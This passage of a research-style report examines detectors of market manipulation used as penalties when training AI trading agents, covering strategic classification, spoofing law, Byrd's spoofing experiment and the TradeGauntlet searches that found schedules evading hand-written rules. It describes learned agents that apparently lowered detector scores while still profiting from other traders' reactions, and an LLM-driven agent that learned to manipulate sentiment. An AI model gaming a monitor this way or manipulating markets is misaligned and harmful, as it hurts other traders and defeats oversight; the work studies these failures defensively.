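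The obvious response is to refit the detector on the agent's new order streams. In these streams, $x_1$ is the same for manipulators and honest traders, so the refitted detector gives it no weight. Suppose the weight on $x_2$ rises to 2. The disguised manipulation scores 4 again, and each point now costs 2 to remove, so a single refit stops the agent from manipulating at any λ above 2, including λ = 3.

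With λ = 1, the agent goes on manipulating, and since $x_1$ no longer affects the score, it drops the disguise and saves the cost of 1. If the developer refits on the latest streams only, the detector returns to its original weights, because those streams show the original pattern, and the agent puts the disguise back on. Keeping the old examples in the training data can stop this cycle, because both features then help the detector fit the data. But at λ = 1 the agent would still manipulate unless the weight on $x_2$ exceeded 4.

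The example also makes refitting look more effective than it is likely to be, because it has only one incidental feature. With dozens of them, the refitted detector may put its weight on another that is just as easy to change. Someone must also label the new streams correctly for every refit. In a simulator, the developer can do that by checking the effect on prices, but a surveillance desk would probably label successfully disguised manipulation as legitimate.

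### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied classifiers whose subjects adapt to them under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant starts with features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$, choosing

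$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y\; f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Since acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, Contestant changes $x$ only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants $f(\Delta(x))$ to match the correct label of the *original* $x$.

Their example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. Once the school uses the number of books for admission, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families with at least 50 books, and a family will buy up to 19 more to get in. The school should then require 69. A family with 50 will buy enough to qualify, and a family with 49 won't. The classifier works again, but deserving families near the line have to buy up to 19 useless books. In surveillance, the corresponding fix is a stricter detector, which would burden honest traders who look a little suspicious.

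Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier for a class of costs like this one, which depend on a value for the starting point and a value for the end point. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when gaming was modest and the cost function was partly wrong. For general costs the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), even finding a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, is intractable in general unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These are worst-case results, so a particular detector may be much easier to design.

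A trading agent fits the model approximately. The model assumes that Contestant knows the classifier, which is close enough to true here, because the agent never reads the detector's code but learns much the same thing from thousands of scores. The assumption holds less well for an exchange's secret detector, although Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. The model also assumes that Jury knows what each change costs. A developer could estimate this by measuring how profit falls as the agent alters one feature at a time, but only for changes the developer has thought of. Finally, the model assumes that Contestant chooses the best possible $y$, while training finds good strategies but rarely the best one.

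The assumption that fits worst is that the correct label belongs to the original input. This holds for a pupil whose parents buy books, because the purchase doesn't change the pupil's ability, but an agent's orders are its conduct. If the agent responds to the detector by no longer misleading anyone, it has become honest, and a low score is correct. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) relaxes the assumption by allowing changes in features to change the true outcome, and it separates causal variables from merely correlated ones and unobserved ones. This version is more useful to a developer because the penalty is meant to change what the agent does.

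### Why encouraging honesty takes causal knowledge

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming. If $Y$ is the quality that matters, a classifier encourages improvement when the average $Y$ is higher after people adapt to the classifier than it was before. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. For the trading agent, $Y$ could be minus the distortion that its orders cause in other traders' prices.

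"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that a method that could always find a classifier that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could also be used to discover causes. To learn which of two variables known to be connected influences the other, one can treat the second as the quality to improve and let people change only the first. If some classifier leads to improvement, the first variable must influence the second. If none does, the influence runs the other way. Repeating this for every connected pair recovers the direction of every causal link. Observational data generally can't reveal those directions, so the method must have obtained causal knowledge from another source.

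Labeled records of past order streams are observational data, so however many cases they contain, they can show which features accompany manipulation but generally not which ones produce the price effect. Miller and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the problem unsolvable, because experiments can supply the missing knowledge. A developer with a simulator can run such experiments easily by changing one feature of an agent's orders, replaying the same day and measuring how prices differ. But the simulated traders respond as someone programmed or fitted them to, so a feature that has no effect in the simulator may have one on a real exchange.

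Miller and colleagues show that a detector need not be limited to causal features. In their counterexample, a classifier uses only a consequence of quality, yet people still improve their quality because changing the cause and the consequence together is easier than faking the consequence alone. The share of a trader's large orders that are filled may be a feature of this kind. It doesn't cause the deception, but a spoofer who raises it ends up with unwanted positions, while an honest trader raises it by placing orders they want filled. Such a feature can deter manipulation as long as faking it remains expensive.

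### Performative prediction and repeated retraining

In 2020 researchers introduced a broader framework, performative prediction, which includes strategic classification as a special case. It covers any model whose use changes the data it will later see. If $Q(\theta)$ is the distribution of order streams when the detector has parameters θ, and $\ell$ measures its errors, each round of retraining computes

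$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The process has reached a stable point when retraining returns the same detector. A central theorem gives conditions under which retraining reaches such a point. The data must shift by at most ε for each unit of change in θ, and ε must be smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum and β how fast its slope can change. So traders must respond only mildly to changes in the detector, relative to how firmly the data determine it.

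A single trained agent fits this assumption poorly. In the two-feature example with λ = 1, the agent drops or restores its disguise as soon as the weight on $x_1$ crosses 1. A tiny change in the detector then produces a large change in the data, and no value of ε is big enough, which is why the example cycles. An exchange that watches thousands of traders with different costs comes closer to meeting the assumption, because the traders won't all switch at the same weight.

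The basic framework also assumes that the data depend only on the current detector. An agent that continues training from its previous policy carries over what it learned against earlier detectors, so the same detector could face different order streams depending on which ones preceded it. Even when retraining settles on a stable detector, this means only that retraining on the latest data would not change it. If those data contain disguised manipulation labelled legitimate, the stable detector will keep missing it.

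### Intent to cancel

All of this assumes that the correct label depends on something measurable, such as the effect on prices. Under American law on futures trading, it also depends on the trader's intent, which the order stream doesn't record. The Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the federal regulator of those markets, explains that recklessness is not enough and that cancelling in good faith is lawful. A single instance can be a violation if the trader had the required intent.

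Two traders can place identical large bids and cancel them a moment later, one because she changed her mind about buying and the other because she never wanted to buy. Their order streams are the same, so a detector that reads nothing else must give them the same score and will be wrong about one of them. More data of the same kind won't help. When the CFTC was preparing its guidance, an industry association complained that many legitimate practices were "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited conduct unless the law required an intent to manipulate. The CFTC declined to add that requirement.

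A natural reply is that courts can't read minds either, and they still convict spoofers. The CFTC weighs a trader's pattern of activity, including how often orders trade. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit appeals court accepted circumstantial evidence of futures trader Michael Coscia's intent. Some of that evidence was statistical. The average order Coscia showed to the market was about 16 times as large as his average filled order, while the ratio for other traders was between 0.91 and 2.64. FindKnowDo's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Criminal Conviction for Spoofing* reports that nearly 36% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones.

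Trading patterns can be good evidence of intent, but some are much better evidence than others. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and his large orders failed to trade 99.92% of the time, which is only slightly more. The contrast between his large and small orders was much stronger evidence.

Besides the trading patterns, the court considered how Coscia's program worked, and found that it would cancel the large orders if they risked trading. The program's designer testified that Coscia had wanted it to act "like a decoy", according to Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017). A learned agent has no designer who asked for a decoy, and its developer may have asked for the opposite. Coscia's program also wasn't trained against a detector, which could have adjusted its fill rates until they looked ordinary. The same pattern can be much weaker evidence against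 an agent trained to avoid it than against a trader who ignored it.

The developer can test the policy itself as a substitute for the designer's testimony. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction* summarizes the court's distinction between a legitimate high-frequency trader, who plans to cancel if some independent event occurs, and Coscia, who never meant his large orders to trade at all. A developer could simulate situations where nothing has changed except that the agent's large order is about to trade, and see whether the agent withdraws it. The result would be evidence about the agent's plan that one day's order stream may not contain. The test would still miss manipulation through orders that the agent allows to fill, a kind of manipulation that Cartea and colleagues' market maker also learned.

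### Imitating market makers

An agent lowers its detector score by trading more like the participants the detector classifies as legitimate. For an agent that places and cancels many orders, the most similar legitimate participant is usually a market maker. As manipulators come to resemble market makers, the detector has to flag more market makers to catch the same share of manipulators.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the harm can grow. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trading sessions are manipulative and the rest are honest market making. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and the surveillance desk sets its threshold to catch 90 of the 100 manipulative sessions.

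| Gap between the average scores, in standard deviations | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 420 | 17.5% |
| 2 | about 2,340 | 3.7% |
| 1 | about 6,050 | 1.5% |

The desk catches 90% of manipulators throughout, so a report that gave only the catch rate would show no decline. If the desk can't review thousands of extra alerts, it will probably raise the threshold and catch fewer manipulators. The section on retraining describes a simulation that measured this kind of drift toward market makers.

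When the detector's score is a penalty in an agent's reward, refitting the detector also raises the penalty on honest market making. In the two-feature example, a market maker whose quotes tilt the book by one unit scores 1 with the original detector and 2 with the refitted one, even though its behavior hasn't changed. The four-strategy example from the previous section shows how this can affect the agent's choice. Suppose a refit raises the score of disguised manipulation from 0.05 to 0.45, and the score of honest market making from 0.15 to 0.30 because the two now look alike. At λ = 12, disguised manipulation is then worth 0.60 and market making −0.60, while cautious trading is still worth 0.76. The agent therefore stops manipulating and switches to cautious trading. If market making had kept its old score, it would have been worth 1.20, and the agent would have chosen it instead.

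## Simulation with the detector inside the reward: Byrd's spoofing experiment

In 2022, Byrd included a spoofing detector in the training of a trading agent. He believed this was the first attempt to stop an agent from accidentally learning to spoof. The agent's average suspicion score was below 0.1 with the detector and 0.755 without it, and the agent trained with the detector still earned far more than honest strategies did. Byrd concluded that it had learned not to spoof, but the other traders' losses in his simulation give some reason to doubt that.

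### A scripted spoofer and its detector

Byrd needed labelled examples of spoofing, but public market data is anonymous, so nobody can tell which orders came from the same trader. He generated the examples in ABIDES instead. His simulated market had 1,000 background traders who relied on private valuations of the stock. Half of them submitted partly random bids and offers around their valuation, and the other half traded whenever the market price moved away from it. Ten faster traders tried to predict short-term price moves from the order book, and they were the only ones fake orders could directly mislead.

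Byrd then added a hand-written spoofer, which bought shares and used fake bids to sell them at a higher price. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days, 200 of them with an honest version that skipped the fake bids. The spoofing was profitable, and the order-book traders lost more as the fake orders grew, up to a limit. The background traders gained, presumably because the order-book traders had been exploiting them and no longer could.

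To build the training set, Byrd cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. For each action, he recorded the type (order or cancellation), direction (buy or sell), price relative to the best price, and quantity. Of the 2,611,707 sequences, 84,666, or 3.2%, came from the spoofer in its manipulative mode, and he labelled all of those as spoofing. A sequence could therefore be labelled as spoofing even if its 20 actions misled no one.

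He trained six types of neural network on these sequences. One was a simple feed-forward network, one was a convolutional network, which picks out short patterns in time, and four were recurrent networks, which process the actions one after another. Because spoofing was rare in the data, he compared them by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

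where $TP$ and $TN$ count the sequences that the detector correctly classifies as spoofing and as honest, $FP$ counts false alerts and $FN$ counts missed spoofing. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The next table shows what one of the recurrent networks achieved on sequences outside its training data when it had only some of the features.

| Features used | False alerts | Missed spoofing sequences | MCC |
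|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 294,816 | 7,055 | 0.000 |
| Quantity | 0 | 15,537 | 0.283 |
| Direction | 3,411 | 18 | 0.909 |
| Action type | 556 | 18 | 0.983 |
| Action type and direction | 88 | 4 | 0.997 |

Adding price or quantity to the last pair did not help, so Byrd dropped both. He chose the convolutional network as his final detector. It made 36 false alerts and missed one spoofing sequence, for an MCC of 0.999.

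The task seems too easy, since the pattern of orders and cancellations alone, without size or price, was enough for an MCC of 0.983. The market had no dedicated market maker, the honest trader most likely to leave a similar pattern, so the detector could do well by recognizing one program's pattern. Dropping price and quantity was reasonable for telling these programs apart, but it left the final detector with no direct information about how much an order unbalances the order book.

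### Two ways to use the score

Byrd's agent learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry $Q_{sa}$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent can buy a set quantity at once, post a bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, cancel everything unfilled, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward is the profit or loss when it sells, minus a small cost for every request it sends to the exchange. It picks actions at random, favoring those with higher estimates:

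$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_{sa}}}{\sum_j e^{Q_{sj}}}.$$

Byrd's first method, reward shaping, is the multiplier from the theory section, applied to each profitable sale. When the agent sells at a profit of $r$, it receives only

$$r' = r\,[1 - \Theta(a_0{:}a_{19})],$$

where Θ is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. Losses stay as they are.

The second method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each decision, the program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, has the detector score the result, and shrinks the estimate for that action accordingly:

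$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_{sa}[1 - \Theta(a,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}{\sum_j e^{Q_{sj}[1 - \Theta(j,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}.$$

Suppose two actions have estimates of 3 and 1. Without guidance, the agent picks the first 88% of the time. If the first would lead to a score of 0.9 and the second to a score of 0, the first estimate shrinks to 0.3 while the second stays at 1, and the agent picks the first only 33% of the time.

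When the agent expects to lose money whatever it does, reranking pushes it toward the more suspicious action, because the formula moves negative estimates closer to zero. If both actions have an estimate of −2, a score of 0.9 turns the first one's estimate into −0.2, and the agent's probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 86%. This may have mattered little in Byrd's experiment, since a profitable agent probably has mostly positive estimates, but a developer who copied the formula would want to fix it.

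Reranking came from a different setting, small text adventures. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues trained agents to play these games, guided by a classifier that had learned good and bad behavior from a children's comic strip. In one game, a superhero could stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. The researchers found that reranking balanced the task against good behavior better than adding the two rewards together. They argued that a sum is hard to tune and can produce an agent that neither behaves well nor finishes its task.

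The two methods also produce different agents. Reward shaping changes the agent's estimates, so the finished agent could run without the detector. Reranking still updates the table from ordinary profit, so spoofing may keep a high estimate, and the detector then has to lower spoofing's rank at every decision. If the developer later removed the detector to make the agent faster, the agent might start spoofing.

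### Scores and profits

Before testing the guidance, Byrd checked that honest trading could be profitable in this market. A fixed honest policy, which bought and sold at the market price, made $517 a day. A learner that could only buy or sell immediately, or wait, made $405 a day and lost money on 5% of days. Both scored zero to three decimal places.

Given all six actions and no guidance, the learner took up spoofing. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days and evaluated it for ten more. Its average score was 0.755, and it earned more than his scripted spoofers at most of the order sizes he tried. The guided learners had the same six actions. The next table gives average daily profits in dollars.

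| Trader being tested | Score | Its profit | Profit of the fastest order-book trader | Profit of each other order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 |
| Scripted spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 |
| Unguided learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −12,070 | −83,964 |
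| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −10,882 | −86,130 |

Both kinds of guidance cut the score by at least 90% and left the agent with about a third of the unguided profit. They also eliminated rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when the unguided learner's fake orders accidentally traded. Other traders' profits also became much less volatile.

The unguided row is an unreliable benchmark, however, because its profit comes from the largest of six order sizes while its score averages all six, and Byrd doesn't give the order size for the guided learners. The unguided learner made $120,997 a day at its best size but only $23,644 at the smallest, barely more than the learner with reranking. Guidance cost the agent between less than a tenth and more than four fifths of its profit, depending on which size is the fair comparison.

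### Did the agent learn not to spoof?

Byrd says that he equates spoofing with a high score from his detector. By that definition the guided agents didn't spoof, but the definition also counts any agent that evades the detector as not spoofing. The other traders' profits offer a check that doesn't depend on the detector. The comparisons below use Byrd's published table, but he did not make them.

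The fastest order-book trader is a useful gauge because it normally makes money. *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues, 2020) simulated ten such traders among 1,000 background traders, with no manipulator present. The trader closest to the exchange averaged a profit of $2,681 a day and rarely had a losing day, while the second closest lost $3,297. In the 2022 experiment, the fastest trader made $1,985 when the honest policy was in the market, but lost $12,070 and $10,882 when the guided agents replaced it. Those losses were not far from the $14,827 it lost to the scripted spoofing policy.

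The other nine order-book traders did worse still. Each lost about 50 times as much alongside a guided agent as alongside the honest policy.

Since one trader's gain is another's loss, the table also shows roughly where the money went. (The columns add up almost exactly if the last one covers the nine order-book traders other than the fastest.) The ten order-book traders together lost about $13,000 a day alongside the honest policy, $768,000 alongside the learner with reranking and $1.44 million alongside the scripted spoofing policy. Most of this money went to the 1,000 background traders, and the agent made only about 3% of it in either of the last two cases. The guided agents did less total damage than the scripted policy, but more per dollar of their own profit. For each dollar the agent made, the order-book traders lost $35 with reranking, $39 with reward shaping and $30 with the scripted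 policy.

One explanation is that the guided agents manipulated the market in a way the detector missed. They could post, refresh and cancel bids, the only actions Byrd's scripted spoofing policy needed. The detector's coverage also had gaps before any agent trained against it, since it gave the unguided learner an average score of 0.755 rather than 1.

They might also have spoofed openly but rarely, though this can be only part of the explanation. An agent that behaved like the unguided learner 6% of the time and like the honest policy the rest of the time would have an average score of 0.043. Even at the unguided learner's most profitable order size, it would make only about $7,400 a day, a third of what the learner with reranking earned. For reward shaping, the same calculation accounts for at most 60% of the profit. The calculation assumes that the unguided learner's score was about the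 same at every order size.

The other explanation is that the guided agents made legitimate use of a larger set of actions. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest policy, but the honest policy, like the restricted learner, always buys at the market price and never posts a bid. An agent that posts a slightly lower bid and lets it trade buys more cheaply. Byrd expected the guided agents to earn more than the restricted one because of this flexibility. A genuine bid can also tilt the book, and the order-book traders follow the tilt whatever its cause, so they could have lost money to an agent that was simply trying to buy.

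The fastest trader's losses are not conclusive either. When the unguided learner spoofed with the smallest order size, that trader gained $63,851 a day, while the other nine lost $118,565 each. Its profit evidently depends on order size as well as on whether somebody is spoofing.

On balance, the table suggests that the guided agents profited from other traders' reactions to their bids. Buying slightly below the market price seems unlikely to raise profits forty-fold by itself, and it wouldn't obviously cost the order-book traders 50 times as much. But we can't tell from the table whether the agents meant those bids to trade. If they did, it wouldn't be spoofing under American law, even though the order-book traders lost just as much.

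Nandi and colleagues define a measurement that could settle the first part of this, the response-dependent gain:

$$D = V_{\text{resp}} - V_{\text{unresp}}.$$

$V_{\text{resp}}$ is the trader's final wealth in a simulated market where prices respond to the orders on display, and $V_{\text{unresp}}$ is its final wealth under the same outside events when prices don't respond to those orders. (This $D$ is an amount of money, unlike the detector score $D$ in the theory sections.) In Byrd's market, an experimenter could take the trained agent, rerun the same days, and hide its resting bids from the ten order-book traders. If its daily profit fell from about $21,900 to something like $500, nearly all of it had come from their reactions. If the profit stayed near $20,000, the agent was making its money from cheaper purchases or better timing. Removing the ten traders would be a poorer test, because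 the agent would also lose them as ordinary trading partners.

A large, genuine bid would also produce a positive response-dependent gain, so the experimenter would still need the earlier test of whether the agent cancels orders that are about to trade.

The source of the guided agents' earnings matters to a developer choosing between guidance and a restricted agent. An agent that can't post and cancel bids can't spoof, but in Byrd's market it earned 98% less than the guided agents. If most of the guided agents' earnings came from manipulation, the restriction costs the firm nothing it was entitled to, but if most were legitimate, the firm gives up a lot of legitimate income to prevent spoofing.

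### How far the result carries

All of the detector's examples of spoofing came from one scripted program, although Byrd varied its settings. The detector recognized two spoofers outside its training data, the fixed spoofing policy and the unguided learner, so it had learned more than that program's exact behavior. But its near-perfect test results are weak evidence of how well it would detect new strategies. Byrd shuffled the sequences before setting some aside for testing, so the test set contained the same spoofer, probably on many of the same days. The honest examples included no market maker, so nobody knows how often the detector would flag one.

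The agent's six actions and fixed order size make the result harder to extend to modern trading agents. A low score from such a simple agent is weak evidence that a more flexible one would avoid manipulation. But if this agent found a manipulative strategy that the detector missed, a more capable agent should find one more easily.

The order-book traders were simpler still. They kept following a fixed rule even while losing as much as $756,587 each in an average day. Byrd's dollar figures are therefore useful for comparing simulated agents, but they don't indicate what spoofing would earn on a real exchange.

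Byrd also kept the detector fixed throughout and used it both to train the agents and to evaluate them. One of the five network types that Byrd didn't choose could have served as a held-out detector with little extra work. It would have been trained on the same labels and so would probably have had many of the same blind spots, but a high score from it would have been informative. A detector that used the tilt of the order book would have been a better check.

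Byrd acknowledges the central weakness, which is that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". He calls for making detectors more robust, possibly by combining several of them, an idea which the section on retraining discusses.

### Later work

*The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, describes the 2022 result more cautiously, saying that the guidance reduced "the appearance of such behaviors". It still proposes placing this kind of guidance next to each trading agent in a firm, with a more general detector monitoring the firm's combined orders in case several agents spoof together.

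A student project at Bowdoin College, where Byrd teaches, showed why that second detector would be hard to build. Warlick, in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, replaced Byrd's table of estimates with a neural network, which can take in continuous quantities such as prices instead of yes-or-no conditions. The new agent sometimes learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it also often learned to profit without spoofing. This suggests that an agent that can cancel orders doesn't need to spoof to make money, which gives some support to the innocent explanation of Byrd's guided agents.

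Warlick also trained a transformer to detect spoofing, and it matched the earlier detector's accuracy of 99.9%. If 3.2% of the sequences are spoofing, as in Byrd's data, a detector that never raised an alert would be 96.8% accurate. Spoofing was harder to detect when several agents shared information about their trades and sent orders through separate connections to the exchange. It might then be visible only in the combined orders of some group of connections, and a surveillance desk doesn't know which group to examine. Ten connections form 1,023 possible groups, and 20 form more than a million. Warlick doesn't report training any agent with the transformer's score in its reward, so the project extends the spoofing half of Byrd's experiment but not the guidance.

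Dasgupta, another Bowdoin student, ran the kind of comparison that Byrd's experiment lacks. *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets* tested whether a broker's trading agent would learn front-running, which means trading ahead of clients' orders. One version of the agent received a list of clients' pending orders and another did not. Some trades by the first version looked like front-running, but when the clients traded on estimates of the stock's value, the two versions' overall results were indistinguishable. The suspicious trades alone would therefore have overstated the evidence for front-running.

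Byrd's next study of manipulation, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), used a similar comparison. A trading agent chose the tone of social media posts that a language model wrote for it, and a second trader bought and sold according to the mood of its feed. Nobody told the first agent what its tone setting did, but it learned to use it to influence the second trader's trades for its own profit. Across nine securities, its average profit was 50% higher than when it traded without posting, and the second trader's losses grew by 14%. These results come from the periods on which the agent trained. Because only the posts differed between the two set-ups, the comparison links the extra profit to them much more directly than the 2022 table links profit to fake bids. Byrd left the matching safeguard, guidance that would restrain the posts, to future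 work.

Byrd has since published a simulator that could support a better version of the spoofing experiment. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that replays every order from a real Nasdaq trading day and lets simulated traders interact with them. According to Byrd, researchers have already used it to study neural-network agents that learn to spoof without instruction. The simulator also includes a market maker, so a new detector could train on honest market making as well as spoofing before researchers put its score into an agent's reward.

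## Simulation of strategy search against fixed detectors: the TradeGauntlet tests

Byrd trained agents to make money and then checked whether they had stopped spoofing. In November 2026, Nandi and colleagues instead started with a trading pattern designed to manipulate the market. They let a search program adjust it and kept the adjustments that preserved the manipulative gain without setting off a detector. The program easily found patterns that a set of hand-written rules missed. It found none that also got past a learned detector, but that detector had advantages it wouldn't have in practice.

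### The simulated market

The TradeGauntlet simulator contains one stock and one trader under test. The order book has three price levels on each side, which the simulator refills every second. The stock's underlying value moves by at most one tick (the smallest price step) every 30 seconds. A session lasts 12 minutes.

A formula chosen by the experimenter moves the price up when the order book is buy-heavy and down when it is sell-heavy. No other simulated traders react to the book. Nandi and colleagues used six formulas. In two, an imbalance has no effect until it passes a threshold, and then the price jumps by a fixed amount. In the other four, the chance of a price move each second grows in proportion to the imbalance. They estimated three of these four from a day of Nasdaq trading in Apple, Intel and Microsoft shares in June 2012. As a stress test, they made the fourth two to three times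 as strong as the Intel and Microsoft versions.

The experimenter can measure the response-dependent gain from the previous section by switching the formula on and off. The unit is the tick-lot, a gain of one tick on one lot (a fixed number of shares).

### Alerts as a penalty in the search

Each strategy in the search is a fixed schedule that displays orders to tilt the book, trades on the other side and cancels. Six settings determine the number, size, placement and timing of the displayed orders. The search program tries each schedule in ten practice sessions and computes

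$$S = \bar{G} - 100A,$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average response-dependent gain and $A$ is the share of sessions with an alert. It draws 40 schedules at random, then makes 40 small changes, keeping each one that improves $S$. Finally, it tests the selected schedule in 100 fresh sessions.

This is the developer's formula, profit minus λ times score, with the gain in place of profit, the alert rate in place of the score and λ set to 100. The penalty is severe because one alert in ten practice sessions subtracts 10 tick-lots, more than any schedule from the original searches gained under the gradual responses.

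Alerts give a search program less guidance than a continuous score, but this made little difference in these tests. Randomly drawn schedules triggered none of the hand-written rules in 36 of 100 test sessions, so the program had many alert-free schedules to start from and only had to find a highly profitable one.

Every schedule in the family displays orders that are meant to be cancelled. The program could not choose honest trading, so the experiment can't show whether a penalized agent would become honest. It does address the two questions that theory left open: whether any manipulation is both lucrative and low-scoring, and whether a search can find it.

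### How the hand-written rules did

Besides the spoofing rule from the opening section, there are rules for similar patterns spread over several prices and for groups of small orders that add up to a large one. Another rule flags self-matches, in which a trader's order trades against their own resting order.

Nandi and colleagues ran 24 searches, one for each combination of the six price responses and four levels of control over the trader's orders. The levels were no gate, a limit on the size of each order, and a looser and a stricter cap on the combined size of the orders on one side of the book. The selected schedules raised no alerts in the 2,400 fresh sessions.

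Not all of those sessions count as evasion, because evasion requires the manipulative effect to remain. In six of the 24 searches, the selected schedule gained nothing, and the other three searches with the Apple response found gains of at most 0.12 tick-lots. In the remaining 15 searches, or 1,500 sessions, the selected schedule made a substantial gain without an alert.

The best comparison is with a scripted probe, a simple hand-written split-order pattern. Under the strong response with no gate, the probe gained 12.06 tick-lots per session and raised an alert in all 100 sessions. The searched schedule gained 9.78, or 81% as much, with no alerts. Under the Intel and Microsoft responses, the original search gained a little less than half as much as the probe.

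The rules against spoofing cover only orders within a certain distance of the best price, and the schedule that kept 81% of the gain had its orders outside that distance when it mattered. Nandi and colleagues also ran searches in which only orders near the best price could move it. The program still found alert-free schedules, which gained 7.30 under the strong response, 2.84 under the Microsoft one and 2.42 under the Intel one. Most of these schedules kept their orders inside the distance the rules already cover, so widening that distance wouldn't have caught them.

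### More search effort and a learning algorithm

Eighty attempts is a small search. Nandi and colleagues repeated some of the tests with three times as many, and also with a policy gradient, a common reinforcement-learning method. Their version keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each of the six settings. It draws eight schedules, scores them with the same formula, raises the probability of the values that did better than average, and then repeats the process.

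The table compares the gains, in tick-lots per session, when there is no gate. Of the schedules, only the probe raised alerts, and it did so every time.

| Price response | Scripted probe | Original search | Larger random search | Policy gradient, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12.06 | 9.78 | 9.98 | 9.68 |
| Microsoft | 5.86 | 2.84 | 5.03 | 4.86 |
| Intel | 4.32 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 3.32 |

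With only 80 attempts, the policy gradient did no better than random search. With 800, it recovered 83% of the probe's gain under the Microsoft response and 77% under the Intel one. The original search had suggested that avoiding alerts cut the gain by more than half under these two responses, which made the rules look more effective than they were. A developer who tests a detector with a short search could easily make the same mistake. Even the longer searches give only a lower bound on what a manipulator could gain.

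The policy gradient is the part of the study closest to training an agent with a detector in its reward. But it selects a schedule before the session starts, without using market observations, whereas a trading agent can react to the market as it trades. This gives the agent many more possible strategies, and so more ways to avoid alerts, but also makes the search harder.

### The gain is not profit

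Under the gradual price responses, the searched schedules lost money. In the settings without the stricter cap, they lost between 15.7 and 24.5 tick-lots per session because they paid the spread on every market order. Misleading the market reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

An agent rewarded for profit would therefore do better by not trading than by using one of these schedules, even with no penalty. The result matters more for an agent that has to trade anyway, like the seller in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's model, because that agent always pays trading costs and benefits from manipulation that lowers them. Manipulation can also be profitable on its own if prices respond strongly enough. In a market with one of the threshold responses, the scripted probe finished 22 tick-lots ahead without a cap and 26 behind with a cap that kept the tilt below the threshold.

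Nandi and colleagues found that honest scripts can also gain from the price response. A patient market maker, which leaves its quotes in the book for a long time, gained 10.7 tick-lots per session from the Microsoft response, about twice as much as the best manipulative schedule. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 17.5. If the developer in the theory section penalized agents for this gain instead of their detector scores, the patient market maker would receive a larger penalty than the manipulator.

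The size of the gains also depends on the chosen formula. The estimates from Nasdaq data are only correlations, so Nandi and colleagues also put a display agent into ABIDES, where prices move only because other simulated traders act. Small displays near the best price moved it about as much as the Microsoft and Intel formulas predict. Displays six times as large moved it no further, and displays deeper in the book had almost no effect after one second.

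TradeGauntlet's formulas therefore probably overstate what large displays can earn. Even the effect near the best price may not come from deception, since some of the displayed orders traded and absorbed other traders' orders. The researchers measured the display agent's extra wealth in ABIDES and found no gain, but the measurement was too noisy to detect a gain of the expected size.

### A learned detector that caught every schedule

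Nandi and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, so the search might have succeeded only because the rules were weak. To check this, they tested two other detectors on the same 2,400 sessions. One is a ratio of orders and cancellations to trades. The other is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of seven session features into a probability. The features include how much of the displayed quantity the trader cancelled, how quickly, and how often the trader used market orders. The regression's design follows earlier work by Wang and Wellman, which the next section covers.

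| Detector | Searched schedules flagged, of 2,400 sessions | Large market maker flagged, of 100 | Other honest scripts flagged, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 | 22 | 1 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 | 15 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 | 23 | 1 |

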